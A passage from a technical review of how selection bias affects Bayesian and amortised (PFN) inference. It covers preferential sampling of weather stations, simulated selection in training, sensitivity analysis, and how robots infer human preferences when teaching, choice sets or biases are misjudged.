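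Volunteered reports usually fail the condition. People write about what struck them, so whether an opinion reaches the model depends on the opinion. Examples picked to teach the model fail for a different reason: the teacher's choice depends on what she knows about z, so the choice is itself evidence about z.

### Preferential sampling

Spatial statistics has a well-developed version of this problem. In the standard example, an agency puts pollution monitors only where it expects high levels, so interpolating between them predicts high levels everywhere (Shirota and Gelfand, 2022, *Preferential Sampling for Bivariate Spatial Data*). Diggle and co-authors named the problem *preferential sampling* in 2010 and proposed modelling the measurements and their locations jointly.

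The model starts with an unknown surface f(x), such as temperature relative to the regional average, and gives it a Gaussian process prior. Each measurement is an overall mean plus f(x) plus noise. In ordinary spatial statistics, the locations are simply given. Here they are random too, and the expected number of sensors per unit area at location x is

λ(x) = exp( α + β f(x) )

The surface f appears in both parts of the model, so the sensor locations carry information about temperature. As Hsiao and Waller (2025) explain in *Inverse sampling intensity weighting for preferential sampling adjustment*, the sign of β gives the direction of the preference and its size determines how strongly sensors cluster at extreme values. If β is zero, the locations carry no information about f and the selection is ignorable.

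Suppose temperatures vary across a region with a standard deviation of 2 degrees and β is −0.25. Each extra degree then reduces the density of sensors by 22%. Over a large region, the average temperature at the sensors differs from the true mean by βσ², which here is −1 degree. More sensors placed in the same way would measure this wrong average more precisely. The joint model can correct the bias because it treats a gap in the sensor map as evidence of a warm area.

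That inference depends on how accurate the formula for λ is. Sensors can be scarce because few people live somewhere or because a road is closed, and if the model omits such a cause, it would attribute the resulting scarcity to temperature. Adding a measured cause of sensor placement as an input helps if it accounts for all of the dependence between placement and temperature. But Hsiao and Waller cite simulations by Gelfand and colleagues in which an informative input was not enough to remove the bias.

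The joint model is also hard to fit, and predicting from it is slow. A simpler approach is to weight each observation by the inverse of the estimated density of observations at that point. For the film viewer, this means counting each dislike four times, so four likes and one dislike become four of each, which gives the correct 50%. Measured by effective sample size, 100 such reports carry as much information as 64 random answers, which implies the same standard deviation of 0.06 as the full correction. But a third of the time, all five reports will be likes. There is then no dislike to weight, and the weighted share is 100%.

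In spatial problems the density must be estimated, and Hsiao and Waller note that the usual smoothing methods do not reliably converge to it. They found that weighting could still improve predictions, although accurate parameter estimates were only weakly related to accurate predictions.

#### Citizen weather stations in North Carolina

In *Mapping urban heat from citizen-collected data*, Kim, Calhoun and colleagues (2026) applied the joint model to about 10,000 weather stations that North Carolina residents had installed at home. Wealthier districts had more stations after allowing for population, and the strength of this pattern varied greatly between counties. Because wealthier neighbourhoods tend to be cooler, a map based on the stations alone may underestimate the heat in poorer ones.

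In their version, the expected number of stations in a district is its population multiplied by exp(α + βf), with a prior on β centred on −0.5. They compared the resulting maps with temperatures from a separate campaign in four cities, in which volunteers drove set routes with sensors. The table gives the average correlation between the maps and these temperatures. The last two columns leave out Charlotte and are calculated from the published results for each city.

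| Time of day | Uncorrected | Joint model | Uncorrected, without Charlotte | Joint model, without Charlotte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Afternoon | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Evening | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

The correction helped in the afternoon, but it hurt in the morning and hurt slightly in the evening. Most of the harm was in Charlotte, where the morning correlation across census tracts fell from 0.65 to −0.23, making the corrected map worse than no map. In the other three cities combined, the correction helped in both the afternoon and the evening.

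One likely reason is that the model uses a single β for the whole state, although Kim and colleagues had shown that the link between income and stations differs from county to county. The model therefore raises its temperature estimates where stations are scarce, even in places where scarcity has little to do with heat. A more cautious two-stage version, which estimates the density of stations first and then uses it in a separate temperature model, avoided the failure in Charlotte but changed little elsewhere. Average correlations went from 0.47 to 0.44 in the morning and from 0.29 to 0.31 in the afternoon, and stayed at 0.48 in the evening.

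Correlation is also an odd measure for this purpose, because adding the same amount to every district's estimate leaves it unchanged. In Durham one evening, the joint model raised the average estimate by 0.79 °C, from 27.07 to 27.86. The central question about selection bias is whether the city really was that much warmer than its stations suggested, and correlation can't answer it. The comparison maps were not direct measurements, since a machine-learning model had filled in the areas between the routes. The study is good evidence that stations are placed preferentially, but its evidence that a model can correct for this is mixed.

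### Simulating the selection in training

The joint model requires someone to write down the likelihood of the selected data and compute with it. An amortised model avoids this, because it learns from simulated examples and the simulator can do the selecting. For the film viewer, training would go as follows:

1. Draw a share z from the prior and simulate a person's opinions of many films.
2. Keep each like with probability 0.8 and each dislike with probability 0.2.
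3. Give the network five of the surviving reports as the context set.
4. Draw the target from *all* her films, including those she would never have reported, and score the network's forecast with the log loss.

As with any PFN, the best possible output is now the posterior predictive distribution given the selected reports. After four likes in five reports, the network should forecast 0.53. Step 4 matters as much as step 2, because the network would learn to forecast reports if its targets had also passed through the filter.

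Arruda and colleagues use this method to estimate parameters instead of outcomes. Their network takes a whole study as its context set and returns a posterior for quantities such as the infection rate. They tested it in three epidemiological settings.

In the first, a study in Munich had tested about 5,600 people for coronavirus antibodies in five rounds. Participants did not match the city's population, and more results were missing in each round. The researchers simulated infections in a synthetic Munich, sampled people as the study had done, and deleted the results of those whose real results were missing. On 1,000 new simulated datasets, the network's estimates were more accurate than the raw rate or the standard correction, which weights each participant by the inverse of their probability of inclusion. On the real data, the network estimated 5.96% in round three and 11.73% in round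 five, while weighting gave 6.70% and 11.19%.

Nobody knows the true rates, so the real data can't show which method was better. The simulated comparison also gave the network an advantage, because the weights corrected for who took part but not for missing results. When no results were missing, the two methods did equally well. The simulator deleted results based on whose results were missing in the original study, regardless of simulated infection status. If infected people were more reluctant to give blood, the network would not have learned to correct for that.

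The second setting was dementia in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of residents of a town in Massachusetts. Doctors could diagnose dementia only at scheduled visits, so someone who developed it and died before the next visit is recorded as having died without it. A network trained on simulated data with these gaps recovered the rates of dementia and death about as well as another network did from complete records. The network trained on complete records made much larger errors when given incomplete ones.

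On the real data, ignoring the gaps led a standard survival model to overestimate deaths and the network trained on complete records to underestimate them. We therefore can't assume that a neural network trained without accounting for selection will have the familiar bias of a classical method.

The third was a French study of how coronavirus spreads within households, which enrolled a household only if a child had tested positive. The transmission model is too complex to write down a likelihood that includes this rule. The researchers compared their network with MCMC on a likelihood that assumed random enrolment. When enrolment in the simulation was random, both methods worked. When it depended on a child or an adult testing positive, the network stayed calibrated and MCMC did not. The trained network took seconds and MCMC took over 12 hours on 96 processors, but the difference in calibration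 matters more. Assuming the wrong selection mechanism did more harm than the network's approximation error.

A single network handled all the enrolment rules in this experiment, because it received the rule as an extra input.

### When the simulated mechanism is wrong

The calibration results for these networks come from simulations that use the same selection mechanism as training. They show that the network has learned to match the simulator, but they would look just as good if real people selected themselves in some other way.

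Suppose the film network was trained on people who report dislikes a quarter as often as likes, but a new person reports dislikes half as often as likes. She too likes half of all films, so two thirds of her reports are likes. With enough reports, the network's estimate of the share of films she likes converges to 0.33, while the estimate from a model that ignores selection converges to 0.67. Both are equally far from the true value of 0.50. If she reports everything, the model that ignores selection converges to the correct value and the network converges to 0.20.

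Arruda and colleagues argue that a classifier can detect such a mistake. They pair each dataset with a parameter value drawn from the network's posterior, then train a classifier to distinguish these pairs from pairs produced by the simulator. If the network and simulator fit the data, the classifier should do no better than guessing. In the Framingham data, its accuracy was close to 1 for the network trained without the gaps. For the network trained with them, it was around 0.65, and the difference from the simulator was not statistically significant.

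The test can catch a large mismatch, but not the error in the film example. Someone who likes half of all films, and is half as likely to report a film they disliked as one they liked, produces the same mix of reports as someone who likes a third of films and is a quarter as likely to report one they disliked.

In both cases two thirds of the reports are likes, and the simulator often produces such data. A classifier can reveal a wrong mechanism only when the mechanism affects the data in a way that no setting of the simulator would reproduce.

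Even then the test may miss it, because the classifier receives only the network's summary of the data, as Arruda and colleagues acknowledge, and can't use anything the summary leaves out. In the household study, the classifier's accuracy on the real data was 0.72 for one variant of the virus and 0.77 for another, with p-values of 0.5 and 0.2. The p-values come from comparisons with only ten shuffled datasets, so they are coarse, and a non-significant result is weak evidence that the mechanism was right.

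A designer who doesn't know the mechanism can also draw it at random in training. Let r be the rate at which a person reports dislikes relative to likes, and suppose the simulator draws r between ⅛ and 1. The network then returns a wider posterior, as it should. But the posterior never shrinks to a point, because the reports determine only a combination of z and r. If 80% of an unlimited number of reports are likes, z could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.80, and only the prior makes some values in that range more plausible than others.

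### When the prior makes strong selection rare

A prior can also accidentally work against the correction, even when the selection is ignorable. Suppose a survey is meant to estimate the share of a whole population that would say yes, and response rates differ between groups visible to the model. A designer writes a synthetic prior with 100 groups of equal size. For each group, it draws the share of yeses uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently sets the response rate to 25% or 75%.

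The designer has concentrated this prior on populations that are nearly free of selection bias, even though it looks as if it includes plenty of selection. Because the two draws are independent, groups that respond often are about as likely to say yes as groups that respond rarely, and over 100 groups the chance differences mostly cancel. The gap between respondents and the whole population has a standard deviation of only about 1.4 percentage points, so a real population with a gap of 10 points is about seven standard deviations from the prior mean.

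Enough answers from every group would still correct the estimate, but slowly, because until then the model relies largely on its prior for the groups that rarely respond. Statisticians call this *prior-induced bias*.

Melnychuk, Javurek and Feuerriegel (2026) present a more general version of the problem in *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference*. They study an ideal PFN, with no amortisation error, that estimates a single number, such as the mean of an outcome that is missing at random. To estimate it, the network must implicitly learn how the outcome depends on the inputs. They prove that its posterior for the mean can, in the worst case, converge as slowly as its estimate of that whole relationship. For a particular population, the PFN may therefore need far more data than a method designed to estimate the mean.

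They also argue that a more diverse prior can make this worse. In their simulations, newer versions of TabPFN were slower than older ones to learn the average outcome given the inputs. The comparison used 24 tasks with one dataset each, and the versions differ in more than their priors, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Their remedy borrows from classical statistics. For a mean with missing outcomes, each observed person contributes

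μ(x) + (y − μ(x)) / π(x)

where μ(x) is the predicted outcome and π(x) the probability of observing it. A person without a recorded outcome contributes μ(x) alone. If a group responds 25% of the time, each prediction error within it counts four times, much as each reported dislike counted four times for the film viewer. One version of the method puts averages of these terms into the training labels. Another changes the prior so that it gives more probability to variation that affects the mean. Both give up the guarantee of being optimal on average under the original prior.

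The experiments estimated the average effect of a treatment, which raises the same difficulty because people who receive a treatment differ from those who don't. The test populations were deliberately hard, and this imbalance varied much more among them than in the training prior. The corrected networks often did better than the ordinary PFN, but only once there were at least about 1,024 observations with five inputs, or about 2,048 with ten. With only a handful of observations, the designer has to deal with the problem in the prior, for instance by making response rates and outcomes depend on each other in some synthetic populations.

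### A range of mechanisms

Often nobody knows the selection mechanism and the data can't reveal it. *Sensitivity analysis* then computes the answer under each of several assumed mechanisms and reports how much it changes. For the film viewer the calculation is simple, since the odds that she likes a film equal r times the odds that a report is a like:

| How often she reports dislikes, relative to likes (r) | 90% interval for z after 4 likes in 5 reports | Value of z after unlimited reports, 80% of them likes |
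|---|---|---|
| As often | 0.42–0.94 | 0.80 |
| Half as often | 0.31–0.90 | 0.67 |
| A quarter as often | 0.21–0.86 | 0.50 |
| An eighth as often | 0.14–0.81 | 0.33 |

With five reports, the intervals overlap so much that the choice of mechanism matters less than the shortage of data, but with unlimited reports only the mechanism matters. The table also shows how strong an assumption a conclusion needs. In the long run, the claim that she likes more than half of all films holds only if she is more than a quarter as likely to report a film she dislikes as one she likes, and a reader can judge whether that is plausible.

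Such an analysis takes little compute with an amortised model. A network that receives the mechanism as an input, like the one for the household study, needs only another forward pass for each value of r. Javurek and colleagues trained a PFN to do something similar for hidden confounding, where an unrecorded cause affects both who receives a treatment and how they fare. The user supplies a dataset and an assumed limit on the strength of the hidden cause, and the network returns lower and upper bounds on the average outcome under treatment.

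The network predicts bounds on the outcome instead of a single posterior, because the data cannot determine where between the bounds the truth lies, and a posterior would only repeat the prior there. The bounds themselves are still uncertain because the dataset is finite. On synthetic data, the network's 90% intervals contained the true upper bound 90.3% of the time and the true lower bound 89.5% of the time. The intervals are therefore well calibrated for the bounds, but the bounds contain the real outcome only if the hidden cause is no stronger than the user assumed, and nothing in the network's training can check that.

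Better data can narrow the range. Shirota and Gelfand point out that the obvious remedy for preferential sampling is to choose the locations well, for example at random. For the film viewer, asking about 20 films drawn at random from those she has seen would give z a standard deviation of about 0.10 with no assumption about her reporting habits. Comparing those answers with her volunteered reports would also give an estimate of r, which no number of volunteered reports could provide alone.

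## What if a fallible person chooses the observations?

Suppose a new listener on a music app is equally likely to like only two particular songs on a ten-song album or all ten. The app has logged three plays, each of one of those two songs, and she liked it every time. Both possibilities fit this evidence, but how strongly it favours the first depends on who picked the songs.

If the listener picked the three songs at random from those she likes, each pick had probability 1/2 under the smaller set and 1/10 under the larger one. Together, the three picks favour the smaller set by 5³, or 125 to 1. If the app picked the songs without regard to her taste and she only pressed "like", she would have liked all three under either set, so the odds stay at 1 to 1.

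Tenenbaum and Griffiths set out this kind of analysis in 2001 to study how people generalise from examples. If n examples are picked at random from a concept h that contains |h| items, their probability is 1/|h|ⁿ. Each example that fits both a small concept and a large one therefore shifts the odds towards the small one, which is called the *size principle*. *Self-organizing maps and generalization* (2018) explains that this principle accounts for the finding that people generalise less beyond the range of their examples when they have seen more of them. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested the principle on a varied collection of datasets and found broad support for it.

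Shafto and Goodman extended the analysis to teaching, where the person picks examples that lead a learner to the right answer. Suppose the learner assumes the songs are picked at random, and the listener plays each song in proportion to how strongly the learner would believe the truth after hearing it. If she likes only two songs, she plays each half the time. If she likes all ten, playing either of those two would leave the learner 5/6 sure of the wrong answer, so she plays each of them only 2% of the time and each of the other eight 12%. A single play of one of the two now favours the smaller set by 0.50 to 0.02, or 25 to 1.

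| Assumption about the picks | Odds for the smaller set after one play | After three plays | Forecast that she likes another song on the album, after three plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app picked and she supplied only the "likes" | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| She picked at random from songs she likes | 5 to 1 | 125 to 1 | 0.8% |
| She picked in order to teach | 25 to 1 | 15,625 to 1 | 0.006% |

Each forecast is the exact posterior predictive probability under its own assumption, and each is badly calibrated under the others. For 1,000 listeners with this record, the forecast based on the listener picking is that about 8 will like the rest of the album, but if the app did the picking, 500 will. Wrongly assuming that the listener picked worsens the log score by 1.73 per forecast, compared with 0.65 for wrongly assuming that the app picked.

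Neural processes normally train on random context sets, which build in the label-only assumption in the first row. A network trained this way would keep forecasting 50% no matter how many songs the listener had picked herself.

### Options the person never considered

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. She didn't notice that the shelf also held a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A learner that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses this example to introduce the problem of a learner that is wrong about what the person could have chosen.

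In their model, a person with tastes θ who faces a set of options C picks option c with probability

P(c | θ, C) = exp( β r(c; θ) ) / Σ exp( β r(c′; θ) )

where r is the reward, the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and β measures how reliably she picks the better ones. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner sees c but has to assume C.

Suppose half of all shoppers prefer the flashy packet and half prefer the plain one, each by a reward difference of 2. Under the two-option assumption, one purchase of the flashy packet makes it 88% likely that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, and five such purchases make the odds about 22,000 to 1. If she noticed only one packet each time, and which one she noticed did not depend on her tastes, the correct odds are still 1 to 1.

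Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the assumed set relates to the real one and by whether the best option was available to the person. They tested each class in four simulated mazes containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in her set, and a robot used exact Bayesian inference to estimate how much she minded lava and how much she minded taking longer. *Regret* is how much worse the robot then did than one that knew the real set, so negative regret means the wrong assumption helped.

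| Class | Was the best option open to her? | Robot's assumed set | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Smaller than hers | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Larger than hers | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Partly overlapping | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Larger than hers | Underconfident | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Partly overlapping | Varied | 2.06 |

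(The missing class, B1, can't occur. The best option has to be in one of the two sets, and if hers contains everything in the robot's, it must be in hers.)

The median regret was zero in every class, because a wrong belief often led to the same path as the right one. This is reassuring about the robot's actions, but its probabilities could still be wrong. Whether a learner is overconfident or underconfident also depends on the options. The peanut case belongs to B2, where the robot was usually underconfident, yet the learner in the shop is far too confident, because a shopper with only one option reveals nothing by choosing it.

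The figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either set, and swapping her set with the robot's gives a pair that is just as likely to occur. For each mismatch that does harm, the swapped mismatch then helps by the same amount, so the expected regret is zero. By the same argument, overconfidence in one case cancels underconfidence in the other. But real learners have no reason to err symmetrically. For example, a designer who assumes people consider everything on the shelf will err in the same direction with every shopper.

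In class B3 the robot can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose someone who hates lava knows of only two paths, crossing 10 and 9 squares of it, and takes the 9-square path. With β = 1 and a penalty of 1 per square, her choice favours "hates lava" over "loves lava" by 2.7 to 1. Now suppose the robot thinks her options crossed 9, 3 and 2 squares. She then seems to have picked the path with the most lava, and the odds become about 1,500 to 1 that she loves lava. In the experiments the largest regret in this class was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. A few such errors among the 24 trials account for much of the mean regret of 2.06.

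Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options when in doubt, since this makes B3 less likely. But in the lava example, if the robot adds the 10-square path to its list, the odds are still about 400 to 1 in favour of the wrong conclusion, because the list includes two good paths that she never knew about. Asking her which paths she considered would help more, and the researchers propose something similar.

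Most of the choice sets in these experiments were random. In another maze, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might when they hear the word "goal". She therefore overlooked a path that avoided the lava. The robot had a regret of 0.67 and was underconfident.

### Literal and pedagogic readings

A learner can also be wrong about why someone acted. In an example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, by Milli and Dragan (2019), a robot watches a person cross a garden and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. A *literal* person just wants to get across, so if grass is allowed, she is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. A *pedagogic* person wants the robot to learn the rule, so she always takes the grass when it is allowed.

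The person takes the pavement. If the robot gave the two rules equal probability beforehand, a literal reading leaves a one in three chance that grass is allowed, and a pedagogic reading leaves none. Here is how each reading does with each kind of person:

| Person | Robot assumes she is | Correct guesses about the rule | Average log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 100% | 0 |
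| Pedagogic | Literal | 100% | 0.20 |
| Literal | Literal | 75% | 0.48 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 75% | Infinite |

The score in the last row is infinite because the robot assigns zero probability to something that is true a quarter of the time. This error does not affect accuracy.

Milli and Dragan prove that the order of these rows holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ for the robots that assume each of them, and U for the payoff. Then

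U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best possible response to a pedagogic person. The second holds as long as a person who tries to teach a literal robot does no worse than one who doesn't. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to a literal person. The log score can serve as the payoff, since a learner minimises it by reporting its posterior, so the result covers stated probabilities as well as guesses.

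So mistaking a literal person for a teacher is worse than the reverse. But for people who teach as the model assumes, the pedagogic reading is at least as good as the literal one.

To see how real people teach, Milli and Dragan used an experiment by Ho and colleagues with 60 online participants. Each participant moved through a grid of tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant two points, which gives eight possible rules. One group earned points only for their own moves, while the other was told that a learner would watch them and they would earn the learner's points too.

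The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second, as the theorem predicts. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with the people who were trying to teach. This difference was not statistically significant, so the data don't show that a literal reading is better for teachers, though they also show no sign of the advantage the pedagogic robot had in simulations.

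Part of the reason is that some people in the teaching group did not teach. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal robot, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways nobody has identified.

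A more accurate description of people did not fix it. A model in which each move is sometimes literal and sometimes pedagogic predicted the participants' behaviour far better than either pure model, but the robot's inferences were no more accurate when it used this mixture. Milli and Dragan give a small example of how that can happen. Nine people have one of two goals, and each makes one of three moves:

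| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| First model, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First model, goal B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second model, goal B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the frequencies exactly, and gives the observed moves four times the probability that the second one does. Only move 2 leaves any doubt about the goal, though. With equal prior odds, the first model says 50–50 after that move, while the second favours goal B by two to one, which is the proportion among the three people who made it. The probability of all nine true goals, given the moves, is 0.125 under the first model and 0.148 under the second. (The paper prints an exponent that would reverse this comparison, but its own data give 0.148.)

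The second model does better partly by luck. Six of the nine people have goal B, so the equal prior is wrong, and the model's error about move 2 happens to offset that mistake. A learner with the right prior would do better with the first model. Even so, the example shows that fitting behaviour well does not guarantee good inferences when another part of the model is wrong.

### When both sides cooperate

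If the person does teach and the learner knows how, the gains can be real. Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020), in *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, study a teacher who gives one example at a time and adapts each to what the learner already believes. Both start from the same table, with a row for each possible example and a column for each hypothesis. A round goes like this:

1. Both rescale the rows and columns of the table in turn until every row adds up to one and the column totals are proportional to the learner's current beliefs.
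2. The teacher draws an example, with probabilities in proportion to the entries in the true hypothesis's column.
3. The learner takes the row for that example as its new beliefs.

One of their illustrations is a person walking towards a goal on the left or the right of a grid. She can step left, up or right. With suitable numbers, someone who simply wants to reach the left-hand goal steps left 40% of the time, up 40% and right 20%. A step up says nothing about which goal she has in mind, so a cooperative teacher steps up less often, 33% of the time, and left 44%. (She also steps right slightly more often, at 22%, so the gain from a single step is small.)

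In simulations with random tables, cooperation usually worked better than ordinary Bayesian learning from examples drawn without regard to the learner. The advantage grew with the number of examples the teacher could choose from. With 20 hypotheses and 20 possible examples, cooperating learners already believed more strongly in the true hypothesis, on average, after five rounds, and their results varied less.

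These gains assume that the teacher knows the learner's initial beliefs, and that the two tables agree up to a rescaling of rows and columns. Wang and colleagues simulated what happens when these assumptions are slightly wrong. The teacher keeps track of what she thinks the learner believes. Once she thinks the lesson has succeeded, every example looks equally good to her, so she picks at random. But the learner still treats her picks as if she chose them to teach, and its beliefs drift until it is certain of one hypothesis, which may be false. From the simulations, they conjecture that if the learner's initial beliefs differ by ε from the teacher's estimate of them, the learner ends up certain of the truth with probability at least 1 − ε/p, where p is the probability the teacher thinks the learner initially gives to the truth. With p = 0.25 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 80%, so up to a fifth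 of learners could become certain of a falsehood.

An ordinary Bayesian learner is safer in this respect. If its examples are independent draws from the distribution it assumes, it converges to the truth from any prior that doesn't rule the truth out.

### How wrong can the model of the person be?

All these errors come from a particular wrong assumption. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, without further assumptions, a nearly correct model of the person does not guarantee a nearly correct inference. Their learner chooses the reward that makes the person's recorded actions most probable.

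Hong and colleagues consider problems with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any finite record of behaviour, they construct a person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small KL divergence in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of its largest possible value. This person is unusually likely to choose actions within a tiny interval around each recorded one. The intervals are so small that the extra probability hardly affects the divergence, but the learner sees no actions from outside them.

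The researchers acknowledge that this person is contrived. The proof also needs a continuous range of actions, but someone who answers preference pairs has only two options per question, so there is no tiny interval to exploit.

Their second theorem is more hopeful. Suppose that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere, both for the real person and for the model. (This property is called *strong log-concavity*.) Then

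E[ squared error in the reward ] ≤ (2/c) × E[ KL( person ‖ model ) ]

and improving the model of the person tightens the bound on the error.

Suppose a Bradley–Terry model expects a person to pick the better of two options 75% of the time when their rewards differ by 1.10, but she picks it 80% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.007. With unlimited answers, the learner infers a difference of 1.39, which is 0.29 too high. If every choice probability lies between 10% and 90%, c is at least 0.09, and the theorem allows an error of up to 0.39.

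Log-concavity roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple maze in which this natural-sounding condition fails, because the same step is best when the reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

For few-shot learning, a more important assumption of the theorem is that the true reward is the one the correct model would infer from the same data. This leaves out the error that comes from having little data. After five answers that all favour the same quality, for example, even the correct Bradley–Terry model has no finite best estimate. The experiments weren't few-shot either, since each simulated dataset in a game about landing a spacecraft had 10,000 observations. Hong and colleagues also trained a network to imitate ten people playing the game, who tended to misjudge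 gravity. The error in the reward fell steadily as they mixed more of this imitation into the learner's model. That is encouraging, but each step moved the model straight towards the right answer, and a researcher improving a model by guesswork can't count on that.

#### Mistakes that carry information

A person's biases don't necessarily make her preferences harder to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges in much the same way whether or not she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road, while one who doesn't care merges normally, so her behaviour reveals her preference. The learner was given how far ahead each driver planned and had to infer which of four possible rewards she had. Its log score, where lower is better,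 was 0.69 for drivers who planned three steps ahead. For those who planned seven, it was 1.383, about the same as the 1.386 it would get by guessing.

The same thing happened in small random decision problems. For all but one of the biases tested, some strength of the bias made people more informative than perfect rationality did. (Chan and colleagues picked the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, so this shows what is possible and not what is typical.)

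Plain noise in a person's choices can help too, because how often she takes the better option shows how strongly she prefers it. If she takes it 73% of the time, the learner can infer that the reward difference is 1, but if she always takes it, the learner can infer only which option she prefers. The theorem about noise assumes that the learner knows these probabilities exactly, and five answers give only a rough estimate of them, so the learner would get little of this benefit.

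The benefits depend on having the right model. When the learner treated biased people as noisy, its posterior was sometimes worse than its prior. This is consistent with the linear bound, because the biases were often large and the log score's penalty for confident errors is unbounded, whereas Hong and colleagues measured squared distance. Chan and colleagues also found that a rough model was often enough. Knowing that people were short-sighted usually worked better than assuming they were noisy, even when the learner had the degree of short-sightedness wrong.

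### Looking for evidence that fits one's beliefs

People often look for evidence where they expect to find agreement. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) argue in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* that this can be the best way to search. Their example is someone who wants to know whether energy prices will rise and has to choose a newspaper. There are two hypotheses, and each newspaper has an editorial position, which they represent by an angle θ. If hypothesis k is true, the newspaper says "yes" with probability

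cos²( (θ − θₖ)/2 )

where θₖ is the angle of a newspaper that always says "yes" when hypothesis k is true. The reader wants to choose the newspaper that gives her the lowest chance of ending up with the wrong hypothesis.

If she has no opinion, the best newspaper is neutral between the hypotheses. The more she leans towards one, the more the best newspaper does too. A newspaper that fully shares her view would always say "yes" if she were right, so a single "no" would prove her wrong. The strategy works because she would then change her mind.

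Brody and colleagues show that if she adapts her choice after every report, her chance of error falls exponentially with the number of reports. They contrast this with a fixed newspaper, for which the error falls very slowly, but their fixed newspaper is nearly uninformative. It says "yes" 58% of the time under one hypothesis and 47% under the other. A reader who stuck with the neutral newspaper would do much better than that. With the angles they use elsewhere in the paper and an even prior:

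| Reports | Chance of error, adapting the source | Chance of error, always the neutral source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 13% | 17% |
| 10 | 5% | 11% |

Both errors fall exponentially. In the long run, adapting halves the number of reports needed, which is useful but a smaller gain than the paper's comparison suggests. The paper presents its sources as observations from quantum probability, which have no joint distribution. But the calculation uses only the probabilities above and Bayes' rule, so ordinary sources with the same probabilities and independent reports would give the same results.

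This analysis assumes that the person who chooses the evidence also learns from it, but a model may instead learn from what she passes on. If the model knows which newspaper each report came from, and she chose the newspapers only on the basis of earlier reports that it has also seen, the selection is ignorable. If it sees only the reports, its conclusions can be badly wrong. Suppose she leans strongly towards one hypothesis and reads a newspaper that fully shares her view. Five "yes" reports favour her hypothesis by only 2.2 to 1, because the newspaper would probably have said "yes" even if the hypothesis were false. A model that assumes the newspaper is neutral would treat the same reports as favouring it by 56 to 1.

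Brody and colleagues add the condition that no source is designed to deceive. They also note that when only a few sources are available, the best one depends on the goal. In one example, a reader is 70% sure of one hypothesis and can choose between two newspapers. One lowers her chance of error from 30% to 27%. The other leaves it at 30%, since no report from it would change which hypothesis she favours, but it gives her nearly twice as much information about which is true. If she cares about how well calibrated and sharp her probabilities are, and not just about which hypothesis she picks, she should read the second.

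### Training a network on fallible choosers

None of these studies tested an amortised model. The results on choice sets, teaching, cooperation, confirmation bias and irrational behaviour concern exact Bayesian learners, except for the driving experiments on irrational behaviour, which used approximate inference. Hong and colleagues' learner produces a single best estimate with no posterior. A perfectly trained network would make the same errors as the exact Bayesian learners if its training data embodied the same wrong assumption, because they are errors of the exact posterior. The studies don't show how an imperfect network would behave, and amortisation error could make the results better or worse.

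The program that picks a network's training context sets also fixes the assumption about the chooser. A designer who is unsure can vary that assumption, as with the unknown reporting rates in the previous section. For the music app, suppose half of the training records come from listeners who pick at random from the songs they like, and half from an app that shuffles the whole album. After three plays of the same two songs, the correct odds for the smaller set are 63 to 1. They stay high because a shuffle would rarely land on those two songs three times running, so the record is evidence that the listener was choosing. If only one record in a hundred came from a listener's own picks, the odds would be 2.2 to 1. The mixture therefore has to be roughly right, and Milli and Dragan's results with real teachers suggest that a plausible mixture may not be enough.

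Real data could replace this guesswork. Suppose some people both volunteer examples and answer questions drawn at random. A network trained to predict the random answers, with the volunteered examples as its context set, could learn how people's choice of examples relates to their tastes. Nobody would have to specify whether they were teaching, what they had overlooked or which newspapers they read. The forecasts would still be calibrated only for people who choose their examples in the same way.

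## What happens when the task is unlike those in training, and can the model tell?

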